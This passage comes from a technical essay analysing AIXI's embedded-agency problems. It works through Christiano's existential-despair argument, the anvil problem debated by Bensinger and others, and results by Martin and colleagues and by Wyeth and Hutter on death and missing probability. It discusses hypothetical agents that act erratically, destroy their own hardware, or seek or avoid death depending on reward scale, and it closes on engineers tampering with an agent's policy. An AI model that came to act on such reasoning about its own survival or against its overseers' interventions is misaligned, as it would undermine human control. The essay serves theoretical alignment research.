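The odds between the two models therefore stay at their prior value. Christiano puts the difference at around 10,000 bits, which gives odds of $2^{10{,}000}$, or about $10^{3{,}010}$ to 1, in favour of Model 2. This is too high even by his own account, because the 10,000 bits were supposed to cover both wires, along with the procedures for reading one voltage and setting the other at the right times, and Model 2 still needs W1. When a commenter raised this, Christiano agreed that specifying W2 takes substantially fewer bits once a program has found W1, but thought the remaining bits were enough for his argument.

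The remaining code might be quite short, because a program doesn't need an address for W2. It could run the physics unchanged and compare each incoming action with the simulated signals. The first time an action differed from what the simulated computer was about to send, the program would override the signal that had matched all the earlier actions. It would still need code to define a signal, choose among the many copies of the same bits in the computer's memory and wiring, and change a voltage. A few hundred bits seems a better guess than 10,000.

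Model 3 needs only the 19 digits of its string and some code to detect them, say 100 bits in all. It needs so few because it directly changes the percepts, which the program already has. Model 1 has to change the right physical signal inside the simulated world.

| Model | Extra length compared with Model 2 | Odds in favour of Model 2 | What A's outputs affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 2 | none | even | nothing |
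| Model 3 | 100 bits | about $10^{30}$ to 1 | one reward, after one string |
| Model 1, finding W2 by search | 300 bits | about $10^{90}$ to 1 | the world, through W2 |
| Model 1, on Christiano's figure | 10,000 bits | about $10^{3{,}010}$ to 1 | the world, through W2 |

Model 3 outweighs Model 1 by about $10^{60}$ to 1, even when the search takes few bits to specify. A will therefore output the odd string. When no reward comes, A moves on to Model 4, which has a different string. Christiano offers this only as an illustration, since other models would have more complicated effects, but he expects A's behaviour to be very arbitrary. The "existential despair" in his title refers to this process, in which A learns a reductionist picture of the world, doubts that its decisions have any effect, and begins to act erratically.

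### Weight and influence

Dai's point holds for every action-independent hypothesis, meaning one that predicts the same percepts whatever the agent does. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. Let $V_\nu^\pi$ be the total future reward we should expect under environment $\nu$ if the agent follows policy $\pi$. AIXI compares two policies by

$$V_\xi^{\pi}-V_\xi^{\pi'} \;=\; \sum_{\nu} w_t(\nu)\,\bigl(V_\nu^{\pi}-V_\nu^{\pi'}\bigr)$$

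Each term is the influence of one hypothesis on the choice. It equals the hypothesis's posterior weight multiplied by the difference the hypothesis predicts between the policies. An action-independent hypothesis predicts no difference, so its influence is zero however large its weight.

Suppose Model 2 has a weight of 0.999 and predicts a total reward of 50 whatever A does. Model 1 has the other 0.001, and predicts 60 if A repairs a broken pump and 40 if it doesn't. A's expected reward is $49.95 + 0.06 = 50.01$ if it repairs the pump and $49.95 + 0.04 = 49.99$ if it doesn't. So A repairs the pump, as it would if it were certain of Model 1.

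Cole Wyeth used this cancellation in January 2025 in one of two replies to Christiano. He called it the baseline expectation for an agent that is unsure whether its actions matter. He is right about Model 2, and the result doesn't depend on any program lengths. Christiano had also seen that Model 2 doesn't affect the choice, but he concluded that an agent unsure between Models 1 and 2 will do whatever is best under Model 1, and so will take no care of its own hardware. This holds even if the agent gives a high weight to Model 2, in which a physical computer produces its behaviour.

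But the cancellation requires exact arithmetic. Ordinary floating-point numbers keep about 16 decimal digits, so if Model 1 has $10^{-90}$ of the weight, rounding removes its contribution and every action looks equally good. An approximation that samples hypotheses in proportion to their weight has a similar problem because it will almost never draw one in which its actions matter. Christiano writes in the comments that such an agent goes "catatonic".

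A commenter under *AIXI and Existential Despair* asked why the probability of Model 2 should matter if it has no effect on the choice. Christiano answered that models only slightly longer than Model 2, such as Model 3, do respond to their input. The commenter then suggested leaving programs like Model 2 out of the distribution, since only programs that respond to their input affect the decision. This would not change exact AIXI's choices, and it could solve the rounding problem for an approximation, although no algorithm can identify every program that ignores its input. But Model 3 would stay in the distribution, so A's behaviour depends on how Model 1 compares with Model 3, and Model 2 matters only because Model 3 is Model 2 with a small addition.

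### What a program must predict if it ignores the actions

Wyeth's other reply is that AIXI does not work the way Christiano assumes, because each environment receives the actions as free input. As long as the movements AIXI observes match its record of its own choices, Wyeth argues, that record explains them perfectly, and is strictly simpler than any physical explanation. (What AIXI should conclude when they don't match is a question about tampering.)

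Model 1 isn't necessarily shorter than Model 2. A program can read the actions without adding to its length, but Model 1 still needs code that applies them to W2. Model 2 has to reproduce the actions only where they affect the percepts, because AIXI scores hypotheses only on the percepts. How much code this takes depends on what else the program already contains.

An echo environment, in which each observation repeats the agent's latest action, makes this easy to see. One commenter raised a case of this sort against Christiano. If a repeater station returns A's outputs, the hypothesis that it repeats what A sends is much shorter than one that doesn't use those outputs and produces the same complicated sequence independently. The table gives invented lengths for three versions of the case.

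| World and agent | Program that uses the actions | Program that ignores the actions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the echo; the agent tosses a fair coin to choose each action | 15 bits | 10 bits, with one more bit of weight lost at every step |
| Nothing but the echo; the agent is a deterministic program of 5,000 bits | 15 bits | 5,015 bits |
| A physical world that contains a repeater station and the agent's computer | 600 bits | 560 bits |

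In the first version, a program that doesn't read the actions can do no better than give each observation a probability of one half. It starts 5 bits ahead but is 995 bits behind after 1,000 steps. In the second version, a program can predict the echo by running the agent's code and feeding the agent's outputs back to it. That program contains the whole agent as well as the echo rule, so it is always 5,000 bits behind.

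The order reverses in the third version, where the percepts also contain, say, a camera's view of the room, and predicting that view takes 500 bits of physics. The same physics produces the agent's computer and everything it sends, so the program that ignores the actions as input needs no extra code to compute them. Christiano replied to the commenter that a simulation of the universe includes a description of A, and that A's outputs appear on W2 with nothing added to physical law.

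Model 2 is shorter than Model 1 when the shortest description of the percepts already produces the agent. Christiano's assumption that the whole universe has a short description guarantees this. He writes that similar problems arise "for identical reasons" when A has only a local model of its surroundings. That seems doubtful, because a local model might describe one room and its furniture without describing how they came to be there. Model 2 would then have to include enough of A's software and memory to reproduce its behaviour, while Model 1 could leave out the contents of the box. If the software takes 5,000 bits and the splice rule 300, Model 1 is 4,700 bits shorter, provided that the percepts don't already show A what is inside the box.

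Randomness inside the computer also helps Model 1, though a deterministic agent never produces this evidence. Suppose A sometimes breaks ties with a physical random-number generator, whose results Model 2's simulated physics treats as random. When a result determines an action that shows up in the percepts, Model 2 gives the percept a probability of one half, while Model 1 reads the action from its input and gives it a probability of one. Three hundred of these events cancel a 300-bit lead, and 10,000 cancel the lead implied by Christiano's figure.

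### An exact AIXI at the end of the wire

For exact AIXI, Model 2 is false, because AIXI is uncomputable and a simulated computer can only approximate it. Suppose the approximation picks the same action as AIXI at 999 steps out of 1,000, and an echo reveals each mistake so that the program can correct the simulated computer's memory. If the program gives the approximation's action a probability of 0.999 at every step, it loses about 0.0114 bits of weight per step on average. At that rate, a 300-bit lead over Model 1 lasts about 26,000 steps, and a 10,000-bit lead lasts about 877,000.

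AIXI doesn't always produce such evidence. Its policy over all possible histories is uncomputable, but its actions along one particular history may follow a simple pattern. If it outputs 0 at every step of an echo environment, "always 0" and "repeat the last action" predict the same percepts, so the odds between them stay at their prior value. A single output of 1 would rule out "always 0", but AIXI will try it only if it expects to gain by it.

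Christiano therefore starts from an impossible assumption, since no physical computer can perform perfect induction. His argument is still consistent if we read it as a claim about how the ideal prior ranks explanations of the history that a computable agent produced. Under his assumptions about the universe, the prior ranks Model 2 above Model 1. Whether the agent would discover this ranking depends on how it approximates the ideal prior.

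### Whether a real agent would reach Model 2

*AIXI and Existential Despair* gives one reason why A might miss Model 2. Since A is part of the universe, it can't simulate the whole of it, and it has time to check only a few of the bits that Model 2 puts on W2. Model 1 is much easier to check, because the bits it puts on W2 are A's own outputs. If A treats each unchecked bit as a coin toss, Model 2 loses one bit of weight for each, so 10,000 unchecked bits erase its 10,000-bit lead. Model 1 might then outweigh Model 2, and A would behave more or less sensibly because it had failed to notice that physics computes its outputs.

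Christiano thinks it fragile to rely on such a failure, and he gives three reasons why A would probably reach the reductionist view anyway.

The first concerns how well A reasons. An agent that halved its confidence in a model for every calculation it couldn't check would make similar mistakes elsewhere. A sane agent would give some fixed probability to the model being exactly right. If that probability is 1%, Model 2 loses less than 7 bits in total, however many bits go unchecked.

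A might also observe events inside its own computer that help determine the signal on W2. If it can observe even one, Model 1 gets that signal right only when the physics would have produced it anyway, so it loses most of its advantage. Model 1 keeps some advantage when A sees the signal without seeing what caused it, but Christiano says these cases may be rare.

A's inference module might contain the information that an algorithm produces A's outputs, perhaps just as a computational shortcut. A would then assign some positive probability to Models 1 and 2 being equivalent, and the evidence would eventually lead A to favor the shorter one.

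The second reason seems strongest because it depends least on the design of the inference module, and a useful robot would probably see some of its own parts. Christiano admits that a full answer depends on the details of A's inference and observations.

One commenter suspected that the problem could never arise for a computable agent, because to run Model 2, A would have to simulate itself running Model 2, and the simulated A would have to do the same, without end. Christiano agreed that an approximate AIXI can't simulate itself, but said an agent can have evidence for a program it can't run. He can't simulate the universe either, he said, yet he has beliefs about what its shortest description is like. The objection is stronger against AIXItl, whose time limit would keep it from ever using Model 2 in full.

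### Whether the odd strings cancel

Wyeth's cancellation doesn't cover Model 3, which predicts different rewards for different outputs. A commenter under *AIXI and Existential Despair* proposed another kind of cancellation, which pairs every model in which some string adds an amount to the reward with a model in which the same string subtracts that amount. The two should be equally complex, so their influences should cancel, and the whole family should affect A's choice as little as Model 2 does. Christiano had already compared the situation to Pascal's Wager in the essay. He allowed that all the strange models might cancel and leave normal behaviour, but found this "outlandishly unlikely".

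Christiano has the stronger argument, partly because rewards are bounded. A would avoid odd strings when its rewards are high and seek them out when they are low. Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1, and A currently gets 0.9 at each step. In one model, a certain string raises the next reward to 1, and in an equally long model, it lowers the next reward to 0. If each model has weight $w$, sending the string changes the expected reward by $w(0.1-0.9) = -0.8w$, so A avoids it. If A currently gets only 0.2, the change is $w(0.8-0.2) = +0.6w$, so A wants to try it.

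The two programs may also differ slightly in length. If the one that raises the reward is one bit shorter, it has twice the weight, and a third of the pair's combined weight remains uncancelled. Adding more programs doesn't average such differences away, because weight falls so steeply with length that the few shortest programs about a string make up most of the total. Which programs are shortest depends on the reference machine.

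With the lengths in the table of models, Model 3 has about $10^{60}$ times the weight of Model 1. The pairs would therefore have to cancel to within roughly one part in $10^{60}$ before ordinary consequences could determine what A does, unless ordinary stakes were enormously larger than the promised rewards. The problem can't be confined to a few strange outputs, because whatever A sends completes some string.

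If Model 1 is shorter than Model 2, as it may be for an agent with a local model of its surroundings, the odd-string models build on Model 1 instead. Each adds about 100 bits, so it has around $10^{-30}$ of Model 1's weight. These models could still matter in a close decision, but they would no longer outweigh ordinary consequences. Christiano's prediction thus depends on Model 2 being shorter than Model 1 and on the splice rule being much longer than the code for an arbitrary trigger.

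### Trying the strings one by one

A can test Model 3 by sending its string. If the predicted reward doesn't arrive, the model's weight falls to zero. The odds between Models 1 and 2 stay the same, but Model 3 no longer has an arbitrary influence on A. We might hope that A will run out of odd strings to test and that its behavior will stabilize.

A can get through the short strings quickly. It can send all 524,288 strings of 19 binary digits in only 524,306 steps by overlapping them, since a sequence exists in which each appears exactly once. Longer strings are harder to get through. Suppose the code for a trigger takes 80 bits apart from the string itself. If Model 1 is 300 bits longer than Model 2, every string with a description of fewer than about 220 bits gives a model that outweighs Model 1. There are up to about $10^{66}$ such strings. An agent that had tested a billion strings per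 second since the Big Bang would have tried about $4 \times 10^{26}$.

With a splice rule of only 100 bits, there would be at most about a million such strings. A could get through most of them in a reasonable time, although a few would be very long strings with short descriptions, like a trillion zeros. The duration of A's erratic period is therefore extremely sensitive to the length of the splice rule, which nobody knows.

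A failed test of a string rules out the shortest program that rewards it, but longer ones remain. Such a program can reward the string only if A sends it after step $n$, and agree with Model 2 until then. Specifying $n$ adds 20 to 29 bits for a typical step near the millionth, so each of these programs has perhaps a millionth of the shortest one's weight or less. They can still outweigh Model 1 by a wide margin, so A may have reason to send the same string again later.

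A expects to lose almost nothing by running the tests. Under Model 2, no output makes any difference. Under Model 1, a string might switch off a pump or drive a robot into a wall, but Model 1 has $10^{-60}$ times the weight of Model 3, so the damage it predicts can't outweigh the possible reward under Model 3 unless that damage is astronomically greater.

### Programs that compute the action and still respond to it

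A program can also make A's percepts depend on its choice without treating that choice as an intervention from outside physics. In the comments under *AIXI and Existential Despair*, one reader described a class of such programs, called B. Each B contains a program for the world, with A inside it, and also has access to A's own program. Given a possible output of A, B computes what the world would be like if A's program produced that output, and returns the percepts A would then receive. On A's actual history, B predicts the same percepts as Models 1 and 2.

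An agent that believed B would act on Dai's updateless decision theory, which roughly means choosing as if it were settling what its own program outputs, wherever that program runs. If the world contains a second computer with the same software and inputs, a change in A's hypothetical output changes what B predicts for both machines. Under Model 1, the change would affect only W2. B is therefore closer than P or R to the idea that a physical object is carrying out this very deliberation, because in B a different choice means that the object computed something different.

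The commenter thought that some initial history of percepts might turn AIXI into a competent agent that could reason about itself and cooperate with its copies, but couldn't tell whether this would happen without deliberate training. Christiano doubted that training could ever make A believe B, even if it made A act as if it believed B.

Program length gives some support to this doubt. B omits the splice rule, but it must include A's program in a form that allows reasoning about it, and a method for working out what would follow if A output something it doesn't. If these take more bits than the splice rule, Model 1 outweighs B. Observation won't change the odds, because the two predict the same percepts along A's actual history.

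## Experience that ends with the body against experience that continues

Each of Christiano's models takes A's percepts from the wire W1, which leaves open what A would receive if something crushed the wire or the computer behind it. The best-known criticism of AIXI concerns this case. *Anvil Problem*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, credits it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky predicted that AIXI and its computable variant AIXItl would eventually "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens", since neither can represent an outside event that changes its own computation.

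In 2013 and 2014, Bensinger argued at length, on Yudkowsky's behalf and his own, that AIXI will always expect more percepts after the anvil hits it and is therefore liable to destroy itself. That belief alone would not make AIXI drop the anvil on itself, since it would also need something to gain from doing so. V_V remarked in the comments that religious people wear helmets where heavy things might fall on them. In a reply to Cyan, Bensinger accepted that his criticism would be very wrong if AIXI started without a concept of death and eventually arrived at one.

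### Teaching AIXI to avoid anvils

Xia, who defends AIXI in the dialogue, suggests that an operator train it by lowering its reward a little whenever it starts to lift the anvil or approaches the rim of a volcano. AIXI would then learn to keep away without any notion of death. Bensinger objects that AIXI would learn to avoid only what its operators consider deadly, not threats they had overlooked. It might also suspect that there is a large reward at the bottom of the cliff, since small punishments near the edge are no evidence about the bottom. And it would notice that punishments come when a hand moves towards a button, so it would expect none when nobody is there.

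Suppose AIXI has 100 steps left and earns a reward of 0.5 at each, where the maximum is 1. If jumping for the heap of reward leads either to the maximum at every later step or to nothing, AIXI jumps only if it gives the maximum a probability above 50%. If it earns only 0.1 per step, a probability above 10% is enough. AIXI is therefore more inclined to risk its hardware when its trainers give it little reward, and punishment can make it more likely to jump if it expects the punishment to continue on the ledge but not below.

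In reply to the general complaint, Cyan said that children make exactly this kind of mistake, and that Cyan's own would have been maimed or killed long ago if their parents hadn't watched them. One of three unnamed AIXI researchers whose comments Bensinger collected said similarly that any learning agent may drop an anvil before it has learned that anvils are dangerous, whether or not it knows its own algorithm. Bensinger replies that a newborn is ignorant, and more data will help, but that AIXI has a bad prior and would go on making the mistake with any amount of data. If he is right, the shortest programs that fit AIXI's history must predict survival, so the argument depends on program length.

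### Whether an ending needs extra code

Xia proposes two ways to include death in AIXI's hypothesis class. One adds a special symbol to AIXI's percepts and removes every program that prints anything else after it. The other adds programs that halt. Bensinger answers that a machine that can print 0, print 1 or halt is more complicated than one that can only print 0 or 1, and that the shortest program that reproduces AIXI's experience so far won't include a halting rule that has never been used. He compares AIXI to someone who gets burned or cut in some implausible way each time they try to start the toaster. Even after a morning of this, they would hardly conclude that the next attempt will end the universe.

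The hypothesis class already includes programs whose output ends, though, and they need no special instruction to end it. Cole Wyeth pointed out in a later comment on the dialogue that some programs loop forever without printing anything more. But specifying when the output stops may take extra bits. To turn "always 0" into "0 until step $n$, then nothing", we have to add a description of $n$, as with any other late exception to a law. So Bensinger is right about programs that only continue a pattern in the percepts, because for them death at the anvil would be one arbitrary exception among many.

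A program that simulates a world can stop the percepts at the right time without any code for death or a step number. Suppose its read-out rule is "run the physics until the processor next reads its input register, print what the register contains, and repeat". Once an anvil has flattened the processor, the simulation runs on but never reaches another read, and we would have to add code to make the program print anything more. Because the simulated world continues after the percepts stop, this also answers Bensinger's remark in the comments that a halting program predicts the end of everything and can't describe a world that AIXI has left.

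Xia gives the example of the sequence 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, for which one of the best predictions is 2 followed by zeros forever. Bensinger accepts the example but thinks a cliff is different, because AIXI reaches the edge with a complicated history in which every run of zeros has eventually ended in a 1 and every punishment has stopped. The simplest program that fits this history is therefore unlikely to predict zeros forever after the jump. This seems wrong for an agent that has learned some physics. Its best program computes what happens to a camera at the bottom of a cliff and applies the read-out rule to the wreckage, rather than extrapolating from past rewards.

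Another of the anonymous researchers estimated the prior probability of dying at step $t$ at about $2^{-K(t)}$. The researcher guessed that suitable experience could raise the probability arbitrarily close to 1, and thought this was worth proving or disproving formally. The guess is correct, at least for a predictor that watches a sequence of bits, and the proof is short.

Let $M$ be the universal mixture, and consider a program of weight $w$ that computes better and better underestimates of $M$. The program prints nothing until its estimates for the two possible next bits add up to at least $w/100$. It then prints the bit with the lower estimate and waits again. Each time this happens, at least $w/200$ of $M$'s probability is on the bit that the program did not print. These portions belong to different sequences and can't total more than 1, so the program prints at most $200/w$ bits before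 it falls silent for good. The history up to that point has a probability of at least $w$, because the program itself contributes that much, while all continuations together have less than $w/100$. $M$ therefore gives silence a probability of more than 99%. (The program must contain a lower bound on its own weight, but this takes few bits to state.)

This proof uses a contrived history that is nothing like a fall from a cliff, but it shows that a universal predictor can assign high probability to its data ending.

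### Programs that match the record and then diverge

Bensinger's broader argument, which doesn't depend on halting, answers Xia's hope that AIXI will come to rely on a program in its class that reasons like a reductionist scientist. Bensinger argues that for every such program, there are simpler ones that mimic its account of the past and then predict something non-naturalistic. AIXI would follow the mimics because they are shorter and consistent with every past percept.

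This can't be true of every reductionist program if the shortest program that fits the history is ever reductionist, because that program has no simpler mimic. We can always build a mimic by wrapping the reductionist program in code that detects the impact and then changes the percepts, but the result is longer than the original. The argument therefore needs a separate reason to think that naturalistic predictions about the agent's own destruction require extra bits. Bensinger gives only the analogy with halting, which fails for the read-out rule that waits for the processor.

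Cyan had the opposite intuition, arguing that AIXI discards most non-naturalistic programs as it learns how the world works. Cyan added that a program that is non-naturalistic only about what AIXI will experience after smashing itself has to treat one chunk of the universe as special, which makes the program longer. itaibn0 replied that every program with any weight has to single out that chunk. Cyan answered that AIXI can learn this kind of specialness, which fits naturalistic predictions, but that the kind needed for survival is false.

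Both points hold when counted in bits. Every read-out rule has to pick out the sensor, so the bits needed for that appear on both sides and cancel. A program that predicts survival through an exception needs more bits to detect the destruction of the chunk and specify another source of percepts. But Cyan's conclusion fails for rules that keep producing percepts without any exception.

### Rules that agree until the impact

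Suppose AIXI runs on a computer that is bolted to a bench and has a camera attached. The processor reads its input register once every millisecond until an anvil crushes the camera, register and processor together. The table compares read-out rules that share a physics program and predict the same percepts until the crash. The lengths are invented.

| Read-out rule | Percepts after the impact | Length | Weight relative to the waiting rule |
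|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed location: the voltages at one place on the bench, every millisecond | whatever the wreckage gives, probably zero volts | 55 bits | 32 times |
| Waiting: the register's contents, each time this processor reads it | none | 60 bits | equal |
| Role: the register of whichever working machine best fits a description | another machine's percepts | 64 bits | 1/16 |
| Waiting, but with zeros if no read comes within a second | zeros for ever | 75 bits | about 1 in 33,000 |
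| Fixed location, but stop at step $n$ | none, if $n$ is the step of the impact | 80 bits | about 1 in a million |
| Waiting, then a view of the room as if the camera were still there | a continued mind's | 100 bits | about 1 in a trillion |

The top three rules do not test whether the impact has happened. Each follows one instruction throughout, and the instruction has different results when the machine is gone. Their order depends on how compactly a program can state a location, follow an object or search for a match, and a difference of a few bits would change it. Each of the other rules adds a condition and an instruction to follow when it is met. A continued mind takes fewer bits to specify than we might expect, because AIXI itself supplies the mind, with its memories and choices, and the program only has to supply the percepts. It still takes many bits here, because the simulated physics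 produces the picture only while the camera works, and the program needs its own code to produce one after the camera is gone.

Before the impact, all of these rules give each percept probability 1, so the odds between them stay at the values in the table however long AIXI runs. The first percept after the impact would eliminate the waiting rule, but if that rule is correct, no percept arrives and AIXI never updates in its favour. Any evidence that percepts will stop therefore has to come from another source before the impact.

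The same anonymous researcher who compared AIXI with other learning agents saw little difference between silence and zeros. The researcher wrote that what we call death is somewhat arbitrary, and that a fixed observation such as "black", with a fixed reward that may be the worst possible or neutral, would do just as well. But AIXI's decisions depend on what that fixed reward is. Suppose again that AIXI earns 0.5 at each of 100 remaining steps. In the table, the fixed-location rule has about 97% of the weight, and it predicts zero volts on the reward line. If zero volts stands for a reward of 0, dropping the anvil is worth almost nothing, and AIXI leaves it alone. If the engineers used zero volts for a reward of 1, the same rule predicts the maximum reward at every step from then on. Dropping the anvil is then worth about 97, against 50 for leaving it, so AIXI drops it.

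### An anvil that misses the camera

The rules also make different predictions about an anvil that hits only the processor. The fixed-location rule predicts that percepts continue as before, because the camera still sends its picture to the same place. If the environment also has a splice rule, AIXI's actions still appear at the output port, which is the case Dai described. The waiting rule predicts no further percepts, because it takes a percept only when the processor reads one.

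AIXI can gather evidence on this difference without any damage if its processor runs at a slightly uneven pace. When a difficult calculation delays a read by several milliseconds, a clock on the laboratory wall will appear to jump. A rule that reads the wire every millisecond fails to predict the jump. A looser version that treats each gap as one of ten equally likely lengths loses 3.3 bits per gap, so two gaps cancel the 5-bit lead in the table. The waiting rule loses nothing if the simulated processor takes the right time over each calculation. A cruder physics program that can't predict the delays gains much less from waiting. AIXI can therefore learn that its percepts depend on a working processor, even though no environment has to identify the processor's computation with AIXI's own deliberation.

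The commenter Armok_GoB suggested giving AIXI a similar belief. The agent would believe that it is a "lump" whose output affects a small voltage, and that if anything breaks the connection, time skips forward until someone restores it. It would expect that after its destruction nobody would find the lump or reapply the voltage before the end of the universe. AIXI could also learn this rule from an ordinary power cut, since its next percept would show that time had passed while it was off. A rule learned this way still allows for the agent's return if someone rebuilds the machine.

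### Evidence from other machines and from partial damage

AIXI can also watch other machines being crushed. The commenter matheist proposed putting several AIXItls in a room with cameras, mirrors and a socket through which each can read the others' percepts. After an anvil lands on one, the rest plug in and read garbage. Each might then reason that the simplest program computes it the same way it computes the others, and that it should avoid anvils. Another commenter, cromulented, objected that the destruction of agent B doesn't end agent A's input and is just another percept for A.

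The objection seems right about the choice between read-out rules. All the rules in the table use the same physics, which already predicts that a crushed computer has dead wires. What A reads through the socket confirms the physics, and so makes A more certain of what the fixed-location rule implies for its own wires. But it doesn't show whether A's percepts will come from that location, from another machine or from nowhere. A program that described each machine's percepts with one shared piece of code would need extra code to make an exception for A. A's program doesn't need to describe B's percepts separately, though, because the physics delivers them through A's socket.

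itaibn0's example gives better evidence. AIXI runs on several machines in different places, which pool their data. Each percept is a row of blocks, one from each machine, with a blank for any machine that has stopped working. AIXI can find out by experiment that whenever it loses a machine, it can no longer see or act in that place. itaibn0 asked whether it would still behave irrationally about the destruction of all its hosts.

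Suppose there are ten hosts and nine have been destroyed. Each loss eliminated the programs in which that host's block continued as before. The remaining programs include one in which a host's block is blank once the host stops working, and one with the same rule but an exception for the last host. The exception needs extra code to recognise the last host and produce its block by other means. If that code takes 25 bits, the plain rule outweighs the rule with the exception by about 33 million to 1. All ten blocks are part of AIXI's own percepts, so the read-out rules make different predictions while AIXI can still observe the result, unlike in the case of the twins.

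The commenter lmm asked how AIXI would get from "I will receive blank input from this location" to "my goals are less likely to be fulfilled". The answer depends on how the reward arrives. If each host reports a tenth of the reward, AIXI has seen the total fall from 1 to 0.1 and can predict the final drop to 0. If the reward arrives by a separate radio link, losing the hosts may have had no effect on it. itaibn0 thought that in such a case even a naturalistic reasoner should not particularly care about destroying itself, since its goals would not suffer. itaibn0 left out the case of severed cables, because the agent would then split into several.

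The same reasoning applies on a smaller scale to a machine with two cameras. If AIXI loses the left one and half of the picture goes dark, the simplest rule implies that losing both will darken all of it. Bensinger doubts that AIXI would make such inferences and compares it to people who think that partial brain damage impairs the mind but complete damage frees it. He also imagines that an AIXI with grit on its lens might smash the camera to see more clearly. Both beliefs require code for a reversal at the point of total loss, and the second also contradicts the optics AIXI would need to explain the grit. Blank blocks support the prediction that the final percepts will be blank, but they don't show whether blank percepts then continue forever or stop.

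### Death as missing probability

Martin and colleagues give the second possibility a formal definition. AIXI's mixture can leave some probability unassigned because some of its programs fall silent. They define the loss at step $t$ as

$$L_\nu(e_{<t},a_{1:t}) \;=\; 1-\sum_{e_t}\nu(e_t \mid e_{<t},a_{1:t})$$

and interpret it as the probability that the agent dies at that step. An agent is a rule that turns a history ending in a percept into an action, so if no percept comes, it can't act again. They also define a death-state, in which the environment sends the same death-percept at every later step whatever the agent does.

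The two definitions are interchangeable for an agent that maximises reward if the death-percept has a reward of 0. Martin and colleagues prove this by moving all of an environment's missing probability onto the death-percept. The probabilities then add up to 1, and every policy's expected reward stays the same because each added term is a probability multiplied by 0. This makes precise the anonymous researcher's point, since a constant percept can replace silence without changing AIXI's decisions if its reward is 0.

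Death is worth zero to the agent because no rewards follow it. Zero is the worst outcome if rewards run from 0 to 1, and the best if they run from −1 to 0. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death when rewards are non-negative, as long as some action has a value above zero. When all rewards are negative, it seeks certain death. Suppose staying alive brings 0.6 at each of 100 steps, for a total of 60, and jumping off a cliff brings 0. If we subtract 1 from every reward, staying alive is worth −40 and jumping is still worth 0, so the agent jumps. Adding a constant to every reward normally doesn't change an agent's choices, but here it changes only the value of staying alive.

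They tentatively suggest using this as a safeguard, since an agent with negative rewards would have a motive to destroy itself once it became capable enough. They add that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous. The result also means that two AIXIs with the same beliefs about the anvil can treat it in opposite ways because their designers chose different reward scales.

### What survival teaches

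AIXI doesn't know its environment, and it can learn about its chances of death only by surviving. Martin and colleagues compare a risky environment $\mu$, which includes a chance of death, with a normalised version, $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, which doesn't. The normalised version keeps the relative probabilities of the next percepts but rescales them to add up to 1. At each step that AIXI survives, the weight of $\mu$ relative to $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ falls or stays the same, because only death would favour $\mu$, and AIXI can't observe its own death.

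Suppose $\mu$ has a 1% chance of death at every step and its program is 10 bits shorter than that of $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, which has no such risk. AIXI starts with odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of $\mu$. Each step survived lowers the log-odds of $\mu$ by about 0.0145 bits, so the odds are even after about 690 steps and about 23 to 1 in favour of $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ after 1,000. If $\mu$ is the true environment, every AIXI that survives 1,000 steps wrongly favours $\mu_{\text{norm}}$. But only about 1 in 23,000 survives that long, so few of the AIXIs that start in $\mu$ see this misleading evidence.

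Martin and colleagues also prove that AIXI's estimate of its probability of death at the next step tends to zero as it goes on living, even in a risky environment. This result is of little use when the risk is constant, because the probability of living forever is then zero. It matters more when the danger fades over time so that some agents survive indefinitely. The comparison of $\mu$ with $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ does not have this limitation, because it holds after any number of steps.

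Neither result gives AIXI a reason to think that anvils are harmless. A hypothesis on which an anvil's impact ends the percepts gives probability 1 to the next percept at every step without an impact, so a long history without impacts is no evidence against it. AIXI would have to survive anvil impacts to stop believing that they are dangerous.

### Silence as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter question whether missing probability has much to do with death, and they know of no strong argument that the two tend to coincide. A program can stop outputting percepts because the processor it was waiting for no longer exists, but it can also get stuck in an endless calculation that has nothing to do with the agent's body. If missing probability represents ignorance rather than death, a program that stops outputting percepts represents a set of probability distributions, one for each way of filling in the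 percepts it failed to predict.

Wyeth and Hutter study an agent that handles such ignorance by assuming the worst. It evaluates each policy by its lowest expected reward over the set, which they calculate with the Choquet integral. If no reward is negative and 0 is among the possible rewards, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, and the value is the same as on the death reading. We can therefore stop interpreting the missing probability in the usual kind of AIXI as a chance of dying without changing how the agent behaves.

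On other reward scales, the two readings recommend different actions. In their example with two actions, action 2 gives more reward but may end the interaction, and 0 is not a possible reward. Under the death reading, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3. If silence means ignorance, the worst that can follow it is a reward of 1 at every later step. Always choosing action 2 is then worth 4/3, which makes it the better policy.

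The worst-case rule also stops a shift in the rewards from changing the agent's choice. With rewards from −1 to 0, the worst continuation after a jump gives −1 at every step. In the cliff example, jumping is then worth −100 and staying alive −40, so the agent stays on the edge, as it did before the shift.

Wyeth and Hutter admit that nothing in the idea of ignorance justifies this pessimism, and they suggest looking for a principled way to normalise the mixture instead. The most common proposal, Solomonoff's, roughly ignores any program that makes no prediction at a given step and rescales the others. This would bring the anvil problem back in a severe form. Suppose the processor's uneven timing has eliminated the fixed-location rule, and the waiting rule has 16 times the weight of the role rule. On the death reading, AIXI sees about a 6% chance of receiving another machine's percepts after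 the impact, so it keeps its current reward of 0.5 per step and leaves the anvil alone. Under Solomonoff's normalisation, the waiting rule is ignored after the impact because it makes no prediction there. The role rule then has more than 99.9% of the weight, and AIXI will drop the anvil if it expects the other machine's rewards to be higher than its own.

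## What the agent can learn when its hardware is tampered with

If an anvil is dropped on its processor, AIXI receives no more percepts to learn from, but it can keep running through milder interference. For example, engineers could pass a small current through the processor to make the machine move its arm left when it would otherwise have moved it right. AIXI's definition doesn't allow for this because, as Wyeth and Hutter note, it assumes that nothing in the environment overwrites the agent's policy. In August 2024 Cole Wyeth, Hutter's doctoral student, worked out what AIXI could learn from such an experiment.

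The work grew out of a disagreement between Wyeth and Hutter. Hutter had always insisted that AIXI would not drop an anvil on its own head, because dualism does people little harm; for much of history, people believed in a soul and mostly got along fine. But people can also infer that thinking is physical when they see an electrode in someone's brain change that person's behaviour. For some time, Wyeth and Hutter could not agree on whether AIXI would make the same discovery. Then they realised they had been using slightly different definitions of AIXI.

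### Two ways to go on after an action AIXI did not choose

AIXI's formula determines what to do only after histories that AIXI can produce by following it. Tampering produces what researchers call an off-policy history, which contains an action the formula does not prescribe.

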